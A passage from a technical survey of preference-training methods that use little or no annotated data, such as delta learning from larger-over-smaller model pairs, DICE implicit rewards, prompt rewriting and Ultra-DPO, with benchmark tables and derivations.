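After training with PUGC, the model scored lower on GSM8K and coding than the starting model. Tan and colleagues attribute this to a lack of suitable texts and to a judge with little training in reasoning. Three rounds with fresh answers raised the LC win rate slightly further, to 37.5%, but made answers 52% longer than in the single-round version.

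"User-generated content" also describes the data loosely. The texts came from Dolma, a public pre-training collection, and included code and material from an instruction-tuning dataset as well as web pages and Stack Exchange posts.

### Easy and hard prompts

A prompt's difficulty can affect how much a model learns from its own answers. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, had a model answer each UltraFeedback prompt ten times and averaged the scores from the Skywork reward model, treating prompts with low averages as hard. They trained models with DPO on the hardest quarter of the prompts, and on an equal number drawn at random from the rest.

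| Starting model | Before | Hardest quarter | Easier prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, SFT only | 18.1% | 24.2% | 29.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.6% | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.8% | 34.3% | 34.8% |

The figures are LC win rates, and those for easier prompts are averages over three random draws. The gap is clear for Tulu, smaller for Mistral and negligible for Llama. Xiao and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable models can learn from harder prompts.

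Training on only the easiest 30% of prompts, rather than all of them, raised Tulu's LC win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 34.4% to 38.9% and Mistral's from 29.2% to 31.4%. A random 30% did slightly worse than the full set, so the gain comes from selecting easy prompts. But Xiao and colleagues tried several percentages for Tulu on the same benchmark, and 30% scored highest, which probably makes the gain look larger than it is. On Arena-Hard, the easiest prompts added only 1.3 and 1.9 points.

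*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) also reports that leaving out overly difficult examples raises AlpacaEval 2 win rates by 9 to 16% over ordinary DPO.

Xiao and colleagues tested whether hard prompts fail because none of the sampled answers is good enough to serve as chosen. For the hardest prompts, choosing from 20 samples instead of five did not help. Taking the chosen answers from Llama-3-70B-Instruct did not help either, giving 34.4% in one version and 26.1% in another, compared with 34.4% for the ordinary pairs. They conclude that the model's capacity is the limit. This does not fit well with the finding by Pan and colleagues that better chosen answers consistently help. It fits better with the failure of GPT-4 Turbo's answers in SynPO's direct preference test, where the chosen answers also came from a much stronger model.

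Another explanation is that low average scores reflect the type of prompt as well as its difficulty. After training on the hardest quarter, Tulu wrote answers averaging 1,502 characters, compared with 2,112 after training on easier prompts. If many low-scoring prompts call for brief answers, training on them would prepare a model poorly for AlpacaEval's mostly open-ended requests. GPT-4o's difficulty ratings agreed with this measure in more than 85% of a sample of prompts, which suggests that the scores at least partly reflect difficulty.

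### Rewriting the request instead of the answer

A prompt can also score badly because it is unclear or incomplete, and rewriting it may then be better than discarding it. Lee and colleagues sampled two answers to each of 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts and selected a prompt for rewriting if the lower of its two scores fell below a threshold. This selected about 30% of the prompts. GPT-4o assessed each one on seven qualities, including clarity, completeness and whether it could be answered at all, and used the assessment to rewrite it. The model in training then answered the new version. A prompt could go through this process up to three times.

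With DPO, the rewritten prompts raised the LC win rate of an SFT-only Llama-3-8B from 11.9% to 18.8%, and that of Mistral-7B from 13.0% to 14.6%. ArmoRM both selected the weak prompts and ranked the answers, so the gain might partly reflect that model's scoring biases. When a different reward model ranked the answers, Llama's gain shrank to about two points.

Much of the benefit comes from having GPT-4o rewrite the prompts, even without the seven-part assessment. Llama reached 16.2% when GPT-4o rewrote the whole dataset once without the assessment, and 19.5% with the assessment. Human reviewers judged that 88.4% of the rewritten prompts kept the original task.

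In these experiments, discarding weak prompts gave worse results than leaving the data unfiltered. Simple filtering by reward gave 9.0%. A version of R.I.P., which selects prompts by the length and quality of their answers and the gap in quality between them, gave 8.6%. Yet Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) reported in *R.I.P* that the method raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's LC win rate by 9.4 points over unfiltered data. The studies used different starting models, rewards and amounts of data, and neither shows which of these matters. A filter that worked on one model may therefore not work on another.

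Rewriting also helped less when the model generated new pairs as it trained, adding only 0.3 to 0.7 LC points by the third round in three such set-ups.

### Labels behind the answers and prompts

Each of these methods has some help from a strong model, though not in ranking new answers.

| | SynPO (Dong and colleagues) | PUGC on Mistral-7B-Instruct (Tan and colleagues) | Rewritten prompts (Lee and colleagues) |
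|---|---|---|---|
| New annotated pairs | None | None | None |
| Starting model | SFT on dialogues by GPT-3.5-Turbo | Undisclosed history | SFT only |
| Reward model or filter | PairRM or ArmoRM | Prometheus, and quality scores from Llama-3-70B-Instruct | ArmoRM |
| Seed examples | 18,000 answers by GPT-4 Turbo | None reported | None reported |
| Choice of prompts | Written by the model from web keywords, after training on UltraFeedback prompts | Written by the model from texts in Dolma | UltraFeedback's, with weak ones rewritten by GPT-4o |

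Dong and colleagues describe the Llama model as its own filter, because the filter, ArmoRM, is built on Llama 3. But ArmoRM is a separate reward model trained on preference data, so SynPO does not meet the stricter standard of "no annotated preferences anywhere". That standard would allow the 18,000 seed answers, because they are demonstrations.

PUGC could drop one of its labels, the quality rating, with little loss in performance. With 25,600 texts, the LC win rate was 32.2% when Tan and colleagues kept only texts that Llama-3-70B-Instruct had rated highly, and 31.3% with no quality filter. Removing the trained judge would be harder, because the method depends on a model that can compare an answer with a reference.

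## Pairs made from a larger and a smaller model: delta learning

Preference pairs can also be labelled by model size. Within one family of models, the larger model usually writes the better answer, so its answer can be used as chosen and the smaller model's as rejected without anyone reading either. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that such pairs can improve a model even if both answers are weaker than its own. They suggest that the model learns from the difference in quality between the answers, which they call the delta.

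Let $\mu(x,y)$ be the quality of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The chosen answer $y_w$ is better than the rejected answer $y_l$, so $\mu(x,y_w) > \mu(x,y_l)$, but no better than what the model already writes. SFT on $y_w$ should therefore fail to improve the model, or make it worse. The delta learning hypothesis is that preference training on the pair can still raise the quality of the model's answers above $\mu(x,y_w)$.

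### Weak answers that help only in pairs

To test this, Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback every answer by a model that ranked near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena. The remaining answers came from older models such as Vicuna-33B, though the preference labels still came from GPT-4. SFT on the chosen answers lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, and its LC win rate from 24.9% to 8.9%. DPO on the same pairs raised the original model's scores to 64.5 and 26.3%.

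A second experiment used a quality that a program can count, the number of bold section headings in an answer.

| Training of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Bold sections per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 2 sections | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 sections over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 sections over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 sections over 3 | 6.1 |

SFT lowered the model towards the level of the examples, while DPO pushed it far beyond them. In one published example, the DPO-trained model put almost every word in bold. The pairs indicate which way to change but not when to stop, so training on them may overdo any quality that is good only in moderation.

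The third experiment needed no annotator. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 50,000 prompts, and DPO trained it to prefer its own answers to those of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training with the labels reversed lowered the score to 63.2 instead, and SFT on the model's own answers lowered it to 62.7. The gain is small, but the reversed run suggests that the gain comes from the labels.

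The formula from Pan and colleagues for the policy that DPO learns suggests why this can work. Here the chosen answers come from the reference model itself, so $\pi_w = \pi_{\text{ref}}$ and

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Training favours answers that the model is more likely to give than a smaller model from the same family is. This helps if those answers are better. Otherwise, it amplifies other differences between the two models.

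### Training an 8B model on answers from 3B and 1.5B models

Geng and colleagues tested delta learning at full scale by replacing the annotation in Tülu 3, an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI. The original recipe collects answers to about 271,000 prompts and has GPT-4o score the answers for about $10,000. Many of the answers come from models with 70 billion parameters or more. Their version kept the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, and the 264,806 prompts left after removing duplicates. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct wrote every chosen answer and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct every rejected one. Generating the answers took about 6% of the original computation.

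The loss was a version of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the answer's length:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\,h_\theta(y_w) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\,h_\theta(y_l)\right)$$

Dividing by length makes the log-ratios much smaller, so $\beta$ was 5 or 10 rather than the usual 0.1. The benchmarks cover knowledge, maths, reasoning, coding, truthfulness and instruction-following. They include AlpacaEval 2 but not MT-Bench.

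| Model or training data | LC win rate | GSM8K | MATH | Average of 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 7.2% | 66.2% | 41.6% | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 17.8% | 77.7% | 63.1% | 57.5 |
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the starting model | 12.2% | 76.0% | 31.2% | 57.2 |
| + Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 15.8% | 79.8% | 39.9% | 59.3 |
| + Llama 3B over 1B | 24.9% | 81.5% | 40.9% | 61.1 |
| + Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 36.1% | 83.4% | 42.6% | 63.4 |
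| + Tülu 3's annotated pairs | 32.8% | 84.2% | 42.6% | 63.0 |

The best unannotated pairs matched the annotated ones. Their lead of 3.3 LC points is barely large enough to be convincing, and each result comes from the best of several random seeds.

Although it is called "weak", Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct is about as good as the starting model on average and scores twice as high on MATH, so the MATH gain may be ordinary learning from a better model. The pairs from the 1.5B and 0.5B models are a better test of whether weaker models' answers can improve a stronger model. The 1.5B model averages 11.4 points below the starting model and does worse on AlpacaEval and GSM8K, yet training on these pairs improved the starting model's scores on both. The best model's LC win rate is also twice that of the model that wrote its chosen answers.

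One pair answers a question about how many of 30 cupcakes remain after everyone in a class has had one. The 3B model counted 24 pupils and two adults and correctly answered 4, while the 1.5B model left out the adults and answered 6. The smaller model sometimes gives the better answer, but GPT-4o's labels matched the size-based labels, which always prefer the larger model's answer, on 80.5% of pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels for the same answers gave an average score of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the size-based labels. The length-controlled win rate was also lower with GPT-4o's labels, probably because they taught the model to write longer answers.

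The method also worked on another starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT. It raised the average from 50.0 to 55.0, while training on that model's annotated pairs raised it to 54.8. With the SimPO loss, Tülu's average reached 62.4 and its LC win rate reached 28.4%.

Safety got worse. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, fell from 90.1% to 74.7% with the best Qwen pairs and to 79.1% with the annotated ones. Qwen's 3B model is easier to jailbreak than its 1.5B model, so the preferred responses in those pairs came from the less resistant model. That can't fully explain the drop, because Llama's 3B model is harder to jailbreak than its 1B model and its pairs still lowered resistance to 82.0%. Geng and colleagues suspect that Tülu 3's prompts, which all these runs share, are partly responsible.

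### How wide the gap has to be

The Qwen 2.5 family has seven sizes between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, which make 21 pairs. Geng and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on responses from each pair, using 100,000 prompts. They measured the gap between the two models as the difference in the average scores out of 5 that GPT-4o gave their responses. The trained model's benchmark scores rose with the gap until it reached about 0.55, then levelled off. Tülu 3's annotated preference pairs fit the same curve.

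Training harmed the 8B model in two cases, when the 72B model's answers were chosen over those of the 32B or the 14B model. The likelihood of both the chosen and the rejected answers fell during training. Since both were far better than what the 8B model could write, DPO may have been suppressing good behaviour.

The strength of the chosen answer mattered less. SFT helped only when the answers came from a model stronger than the starting one, and stronger models helped more. DPO improved on the starting model even with chosen answers from the 1.5B model. Once the chosen answers were about as good as the starting model's, stronger ones added little. DPO with chosen answers from the 3B model beat SFT on answers from the 72B model. The comparison somewhat disadvantages SFT, because Tülu-3-8B-SFT had already been trained on human and GPT-4o answers.

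This seems to contradict Pan and colleagues, who found that the chosen answer's quality matters most and the rejected answer's quality hardly matters. Both results could hold if the gaps in their data were already so wide that widening them further would have little effect, but neither group tested this.

### Two weak teachers in logistic regression

Geng and colleagues also prove that the idea works in a much simpler setting, where a student and two teachers each sort points into two classes. Each model is a vector $\theta$ that classifies a point $x$ by the sign of $\langle\theta, x\rangle$. The correct classes come from an ideal vector $\theta^*$ of length 1. If the points follow a standard normal distribution, a model's accuracy depends only on its angle to $\theta^*$, falling from 100% at 0 degrees to 50%, the level of chance, at 90 degrees.

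The better teacher supplies the chosen label and the worse one the rejected label. The loss is the rejected label's log-likelihood minus the chosen label's, $-(\log p_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y_l \mid x))$. On points where the teachers agree, including every point that both get wrong, the two terms cancel and the student doesn't change. On average, the remaining points move the student in the direction $\theta_c - \theta_r$, where $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ are the better and worse teachers' vectors, each scaled to length 1.

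Each vector can be split into a part along the ideal and an error at right angles to it, so that $\theta_c = \alpha_c\theta^* + e_c$, and likewise for the worse teacher and the student. The difference is then

$$\theta_c - \theta_r = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)\,\theta^* + (e_c - e_r)$$

The first term always points towards the ideal, because the better teacher has the larger $\alpha$. For a student with values $\alpha_0$ and $e_0$, a small step improves accuracy if

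$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\; e_c - e_r\rangle$$

The left side is the useful signal, and the right side measures how much the difference between the teachers' errors reinforces the student's error.

In a two-dimensional example, the ideal is at $(1, 0)$. The student is at $(0.81, 0.59)$, 36 degrees from the ideal, and is right 80% of the time. The better teacher is at $(0.59, 0.81)$ and is right 70% of the time, and the worse one is at $(0.31, 0.95)$ and is right 60% of the time. Subtracting the worse teacher from the better one gives $(0.28, -0.14)$. Adding this difference to the student once gives $(1.09, 0.45)$, which is 22 degrees from the ideal and right 88% of the time. Adding it four times raises accuracy to 99.7%. Further additions overshoot the ideal, and accuracy falls towards 85% if training continues indefinitely. Imitating the better teacher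 alone would pull the student down towards 70%.

If the worse teacher instead errs in the opposite direction, at $(0.31, -0.95)$, with the same accuracy as before, the difference becomes $(0.28, 1.76)$. Adding it once leaves the student right only 64% of the time. Training magnifies the student's error because only the better teacher shares it.

This risk is serious in two dimensions, but random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the right side of the condition is usually close to zero. With the accuracies in this example and 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of randomly drawn teacher pairs improve the student. The proof also requires training to stop early enough, and the gain shrinks as the student approaches perfect accuracy.

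The random draw is the weakest assumption for language models, because models that learned from similar web text and similar assistants don't err in random directions. If a habit is common in the student and the larger generator but rare in the smaller one, the pairs reinforce it whether or not it is good.

### When style gives the larger model away

Later experiments suggest that such habits can remove the method's benefit. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, started from the annotated pairs made for OLMo 2's 1B model, for which a judge had ranked answers from many models. They kept the prompts but replaced each pair of answers with one from a larger model and one from a smaller model. The original pairs raised OLMo2-1B-SFT's average on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while the size-based pairs lowered it by 0.14, averaged over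 several choices of generators. Six other models also gained on average from the original data. When Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the pairs, three of the six got worse and the others gained little or nothing.

The explanation they offer is that one fixed pair of generators makes style a reliable clue to the label. If a trait appears in a share $p_c$ of the larger model's answers and $p_r$ of the smaller model's, the trait alone identifies the chosen answer with accuracy

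$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If bullet points appear in 90% of one model's answers and 30% of the other's, guessing which model wrote an answer from bullet points alone is right 80% of the time. Adding more prompts doesn't help, because the same clue appears throughout the data. The clue is weaker when many models contribute to both the chosen and the rejected answers.

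Qwen3-4B's answer was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of pairs, while in the original data the chosen answer was longer in 55%. Pairs generated by OLMo 2 models also worked poorly, but they showed no such length difference. Curci and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on formatting features alone, such as bold text and hash signs. On maths questions, it distinguished the two models' answers fairly well for one pair of OLMo 2 models and perfectly for another.

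This makes a shortcut plausible but doesn't prove one. No experiment removed the style differences and repeated the training. The trained models learned to tell chosen from rejected answers much more reliably with the size-based pairs, but a wider gap in quality could also explain this. The study also used different generators from the successful Tülu run and did not evaluate on AlpacaEval.

Mixing the generators gave the explanation some support. With answers from nine models, ranked in three tiers by their benchmark scores, Gemma-2-2B-it gained 2.00 points instead of 0.82, and two of the other three models also did better than with single pairs of generators. All four models still did much worse than with the judged data.

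### From Dolci-Instruct-DPO to Apertus 1.5

The Allen Institute's next models used delta learning on a larger scale. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes two preference sets with chosen answers from Qwen3-32B and rejected answers from Qwen3-0.6B. All the pairs in the reasoning model's set come from these two models. SFT on that set's chosen answers lowered a 7B model's average from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. Qwen3-32B averages 83.2 on the same benchmarks, so its answers are "weak" only in that imitating them no longer helped the 7B model.

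Dolci-Instruct-DPO, the set for the ordinary chat model, has 259,922 prompts. It combines size-based pairs, pairs ranked by a GPT judge, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations in which only the last answer differs. In the chat and multi-turn data, the team removed pairs whose answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens, because the larger model tended to write more.

| Preference data for a 7B development model | LC win rate | Average of 9 benchmarks |
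|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 23.8% | 51.9 |
| OLMo 2's annotated pairs | 35.2% | 55.5 |
| New GPT-judged pairs | 47.5% | 55.4 |
| New GPT-judged pairs with deliberately weak rejected answers | 47.0% | 57.4 |
| Size-based pairs | 46.1% | 57.6 |
| Size-based and GPT-judged pairs | 49.8% | 60.4 |

The new judged pairs at first did no better on average than the old ones, despite a better judge and better generators. The team suspected that the answers were now all too good to differ much, so it included answers from weak models for every prompt and always used the worst answer as the rejected one. Size-based pairs did as well without a judge, and combining the two kinds of pair raised the average score by 2.8 points. About two-thirds of that gain comes from a single reasoning benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, so the evidence that they complement each other is narrower than the average suggests.

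Another team reused the reasoning pairs, but its model was at first less accurate after DPO than after SFT. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) attributes the drop to a side effect of the training set-up. The model sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, and a mechanism that balances the load between them was rerouting more than half the tokens. When the team switched that mechanism off, DPO improved answer quality and preserved reasoning.

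For Apertus 1.5, a family of open models from Swiss public institutions, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) kept only the prompts from Dolci-Instruct-DPO and filtered them to 245,898, as described in *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*. For the offline stage, 24 models with between 0.5 billion and 675 billion parameters answered these prompts. Qwen3-235B scored the answers from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction-following, and the answers with the highest and lowest average scores for each prompt formed a pair.

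In the online stage, the model in training generated new answers to 242,688 prompts per epoch, 12 per prompt for the 8B model and eight for the 70B. Qwen3.6-27B scored the answers for helpfulness only, because the four scores had proved highly correlated. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt formed a pair for the next DPO step. The 8B model went through only this stage. On the 70B model, online DPO alone produced short, brittle answers, so the team ran the offline stage first.

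A separate experiment on the 8B model compared the stages on two tests of whether answers obey explicit instructions, IFEval and the multi-turn Multi-IF.

| Training after SFT | IFEval | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2% | 74.0% |
| Offline DPO | 80.0% | 77.2% |
| Online DPO | 86.1% | 81.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 85.8% | 83.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, then online DPO | 89.6% | 84.5% |

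Xu and colleagues cite delta learning as a reason for pairing the best answer with the worst. But the offline pairs, which came from models of very different strength, helped less than online pairs from a single model, where the gap in quality was probably smaller. The size of the gap is therefore not the only thing that matters, although the two stages also used different judges and training settings.

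Preference training raised the 8B model's average over the whole development suite from 49.3% to 54.8% and the 70B model's from 55.3% to 61.2%. The 70B model's AlpacaEval score rose from 25.9% to 59.4%, with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as the judge. Its answers also grew from 253 to 495 tokens, which may account for part of the rise in score.

### Where judgement still enters

Of these three cases, only the Tülu experiment did without new rankings.

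| | Tülu-3-8B on Qwen 3B over 1.5B | Dolci-Instruct-DPO | Apertus 1.5, online stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| New annotated pairs | None | Some, ranked by a GPT judge | One per prompt, ranked by Qwen3.6-27B |
| Starting model | SFT on answers by people and GPT-4o | SFT, partly on answers by GPT-4.1 | SFT and reinforcement learning, plus offline DPO for the 70B |
| Reward model or filter | None | Limit on length differences | The same Qwen judge |
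| Seed examples | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Choice of prompts | Tülu 3's | Public and model-written datasets | Dolci-Instruct-DPO's |

The Tülu experiment comes close to the stricter standard of no annotated preferences anywhere, since its starting model was trained only on demonstrations. But the Qwen generators are released instruct models, and part of their quality may come from preference training. The size rule also depends on evidence that the larger model is better at the task. Ordinary benchmarks provide that evidence for maths or coding, but the jailbreak results show that the rule can fail on a quality that nobody has checked.

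## Starting from some annotated pairs and continuing with prompts

A team that has some annotated pairs can train on them once with DPO and then continue with prompts alone. The trained model can be used to score any answer by how much more likely training has made it. This score is called the implicit reward. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses it to rank new answers in a method called DICE.

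### One round of DICE

DICE starts with a DPO-trained model, which writes 16 answers to each prompt. Each answer is scored by how much higher its log-probability is under this model than under the reference model from its DPO training. The answer with the highest score is the chosen one, and the answer with the lowest score is the rejected one. DPO then trains the model on these pairs, with the model from the start of the round as the new reference. In the next round, the scores are computed from the two most recent models.

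The raw score favours long answers. In the first round, the chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Chen and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for each character:

$$r_{\text{LR}}(x,y) = \hat r_\theta(x,y) - \alpha\,|y|$$

Here $\hat r_\theta$ is the implicit reward and $|y|$ is the answer's length in characters. Finding $\alpha$ requires no labels or training runs. A search tries different values, picks the best and worst answer to every prompt again for each value, and keeps the one that brings the average length gap closest to zero. At $\alpha = 0.023$, the chosen answers were on average 21 characters shorter than the rejected ones. The score bands in Meta-Rewarding serve the same purpose, but their width had to be set by hand.

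The penalty can change both members of a pair, as in this invented example with three answers.

| Answer | Implicit reward | Length (characters) | Score, $\alpha = 0.023$ | Score, $\alpha = 0.046$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 2,400 | −15.2 | −70.4 |
| B | 30 | 1,400 | −2.2 | −34.4 |
| C | 12 | 1,000 | −11.0 | −34.0 |

Without the penalty, A is chosen over C, and training favours an answer 1,400 characters longer. With $\alpha = 0.023$, B is chosen over A. Doubling the penalty makes C the chosen answer, although it has the lowest implicit reward.

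The experiments showed a similar pattern. Zephyr-7B-beta started with a length-controlled (LC) win rate of 12.7%. After one round with only new pairs, it reached just 13.3% without the length penalty, so the implicit reward was of little use without length control. The win rate was 18.9% with $\alpha = 0.023$ and 14.4% with twice that value. Answers in these three settings averaged 2,570, 2,109 and 876 characters, respectively. Putting a length penalty in the DPO loss instead gave a win rate of at most 16.3%.

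### Results over three rounds

Chen and colleagues tested DICE on two models already trained with DPO on UltraFeedback's annotated pairs. For comparison, they also continued DPO on about 10,000 of those pairs and prompted each model to grade its own answers from 0 to 5. A Mistral model judged the answers on Arena-Hard.

| Training | zephyr-7B-beta, LC win rate | zephyr-7B-beta, Arena-Hard | Llama-3-8B-DPO, LC win rate | Llama-3-8B-DPO, Arena-Hard |
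|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.7% | 10.2% | 18.2% | 22.3% |
| DPO on old pairs, round 1 | 13.4% | 14.1% | 20.2% | 24.8% |
| DPO on old pairs, round 2 | 5.0% | 1.9% | 21.0% | 24.0% |
| Prompted self-judge, round 1 | 15.4% | 14.0% | 20.3% | 26.5% |
| Prompted self-judge, round 2 | 14.1% | 13.5% | 21.8% | 28.0% |
| DICE, round 1 | 19.0% | 18.2% | 25.1% | 33.5% |
| DICE, round 2 | 20.7% | 18.5% | 27.6% | 39.1% |
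| DICE, round 3 | 14.0% | – | 20.6% | – |

Two rounds of DICE added 8.0 LC points on Zephyr and 9.4 on Llama, far more than chance differences between test questions would explain. Continued DPO on the old pairs helped much less. Even with the reference model updated after each round, it brought Llama only to 22.5%. Meng and colleagues had reached 22.0% with Llama by using SimPO instead of DPO on the annotated pairs, so DICE also compares well with using a better loss, although the scores come from separate pipelines.

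The length penalty balanced the pairs, but answers still got longer. Llama's raw win rate rose by 15.5 points, from 15.5% to 31.0%, while its length-controlled win rate rose by 9.4 points.

The prompted judge was a fairly weak baseline. It had not been trained to grade, and its whole-number scores are much coarser than the continuous implicit reward.

DICE also mixes some of the old annotated pairs into each round. This experience replay is meant to keep the model from forgetting what it learned from them while it trains on noisier labels. On Zephyr, an even mix of old and new pairs did best, reaching 20.7%, compared with 18.9% for new pairs alone. But a mix with a quarter old pairs reached only 17.9%, so the differences may be partly noise. On Llama, the best share of old pairs was 10%, which gave 27.6% against 26.9% without replay and made no difference on Arena-Hard. Replay therefore matters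 much less than the length penalty.

Chen and colleagues chose $\beta$ and the replay share by AlpacaEval 2 score, which lets the test influence training. To check the replay share, they chose it on one benchmark and tested it on the other, and the same value scored best each time.

The gains largely disappeared in the third round. Chen and colleagues suspect that reusing the same prompts in every round contributed to this.

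### Why a model can learn from its own implicit reward

In the ideal case, a round of DICE teaches no new preferences. Let $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ be the model before preference training and $\pi_0$ the model after DPO on annotated pairs. If the next round maximised the implicit reward exactly, with $\pi_0$ as the reference and the same $\beta$, it would produce

$$\pi_1(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

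If training on the annotated pairs doubled the probability of one answer relative to another, this round would double that ratio again. DPO with half the $\beta$ on the original pairs has the same optimum.

Real training stops well short of that optimum. UltraFeedback's answers come from other models, so the first DPO run mostly adjusts the probabilities of text the model would rarely write. The resulting model's implicit reward can still rank its own answers, and training on those rankings changes what it writes. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is one of the main sources of the gain, and the poor results from more training on the old pairs support this explanation.

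A model's implicit reward can also give high scores to good answers that the model almost never produces. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that the reward can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If $\delta/\beta = 3$, that factor is about 20, so correct answers that started at one in a million could rise to only about 20 in a million.

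They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on correct and incorrect routes ranked new pairs with 99.3% accuracy but could not generate a single correct route. DICE needs somewhat more than accurate ranking, because at least one of the 16 sampled answers has to be good.

The same mechanism repeats the mistakes of the first round. If the annotated pairs made a useless habit more likely, the implicit reward scores that habit highly, and the next round strengthens it. The length gap of 1,031 characters is an example that is easy to measure and correct, but other habits may be harder to find.

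Razin and colleagues found that implicit rewards depend heavily on the exact words in an answer. Raising the reward of one answer may leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged or even lower it. An ordinary reward model, which computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer, was usually more accurate than the implicit reward on UltraFeedback's test answers and on paraphrases and translations of them. On maths and code, which neither kind was trained on, the implicit reward did as well or better. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) also reports that implicit rewards consistently did worse than trained reward models.

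Chen and colleagues found the opposite on 500 pairs of Zephyr's answers. Zephyr's implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of them, compared with 62.4% for a reward model trained from the same SFT model on the same annotated pairs. An outside reward model trained on 555,000 pairs agreed on 65.6%. However, the 500 pairs came from DICE's first-round dataset, which pairs the answers that the implicit reward scored highest and lowest. The test therefore used the pairs with the largest differences in implicit reward, which probably favours that reward over the other two models.

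### Ultra-DPO keeps the annotated pairs in the loss

DICE finishes DPO before it begins ranking new answers. He, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Ultra-DPO*, combine the two in a single stage. At each step, the model trains on an annotated pair with the usual DPO loss and also writes two new answers to the same prompt. The implicit reward scores these answers, and a small extra term makes the higher-scoring one more likely. The full objective, which training maximises, is

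$$\mathcal{J} = -\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\hat r_\theta(x,y) - \beta_2\,h_\theta(y)\big]$$

where $h_\theta(y)$ is the answer's log-ratio of policy to reference, and $\hat r_\theta = \beta_1 h_\theta$ is the implicit reward, treated as a fixed number when computing the gradient. The gradient of the extra term then simplifies to

$$\lambda(\beta_1-\beta_2)\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

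With $\beta_1 > \beta_2$, the setting that worked best, the extra term therefore pushes the model further from the reference model in whatever direction it has already moved. Only the annotated pairs determine whether that direction is good, which is why the weight $\lambda$ has to stay small.

| Weight $\lambda$ | Highest win rate during training | Final win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.1% | 83.1% |
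| 0.01 | 83.9% | 83.9% |
| 0.03 | 87.8% | 87.8% |
| 0.05 | 86.9% | 54.9% |
| 0.10 | 83.1% | 2.2% |

These win rates come from HH-RLHF, a set of about 170,000 human comparisons of chat replies. GPT-5.2 judged the trained model's replies against the SFT model's. The best weight is close to a weight that makes the model collapse, so anyone using the method needs a reliable way to detect collapse.

The main experiments compared Ultra-DPO with several preference losses, including DPO and SimPO, and with four reinforcement learning methods, including PPO and GRPO. GRPO scores several answers to a prompt with a reward model and favours those that score above the group's average. All methods started from versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The AlpacaEval scores are for models trained on UltraFeedback. They also use the SFT model as the opponent, so they are not comparable with the usual AlpacaEval scores.

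| Method | HH-RLHF win rate | AlpacaEval 2, LC win rate | GPU-hours on HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.3% | 68.7% | 18.7 |
| SimPO | 83.0% | 71.8% | – |
| PPO | 80.9% | 72.8% | 58.1 |
| GRPO | 81.6% | 73.3% | 30.6 |
| Ultra-DPO | 87.8% | 77.9% | 27.9 |

Ultra-DPO beats DPO by 9.2 points in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval but uses about 49% more computation. It uses slightly less computation than GRPO because it doesn't need a separate reward model, which took 12.5 of GRPO's GPU-hours to train. On HH-RLHF, Ultra-DPO beats DPO by 3.5 points. Over three training runs, the standard deviation was 0.5 points for DPO and 0.8 for Ultra-DPO. With a Llama model trained on a third dataset, Ultra-DPO scored 69.3% and DPO 65.8%.

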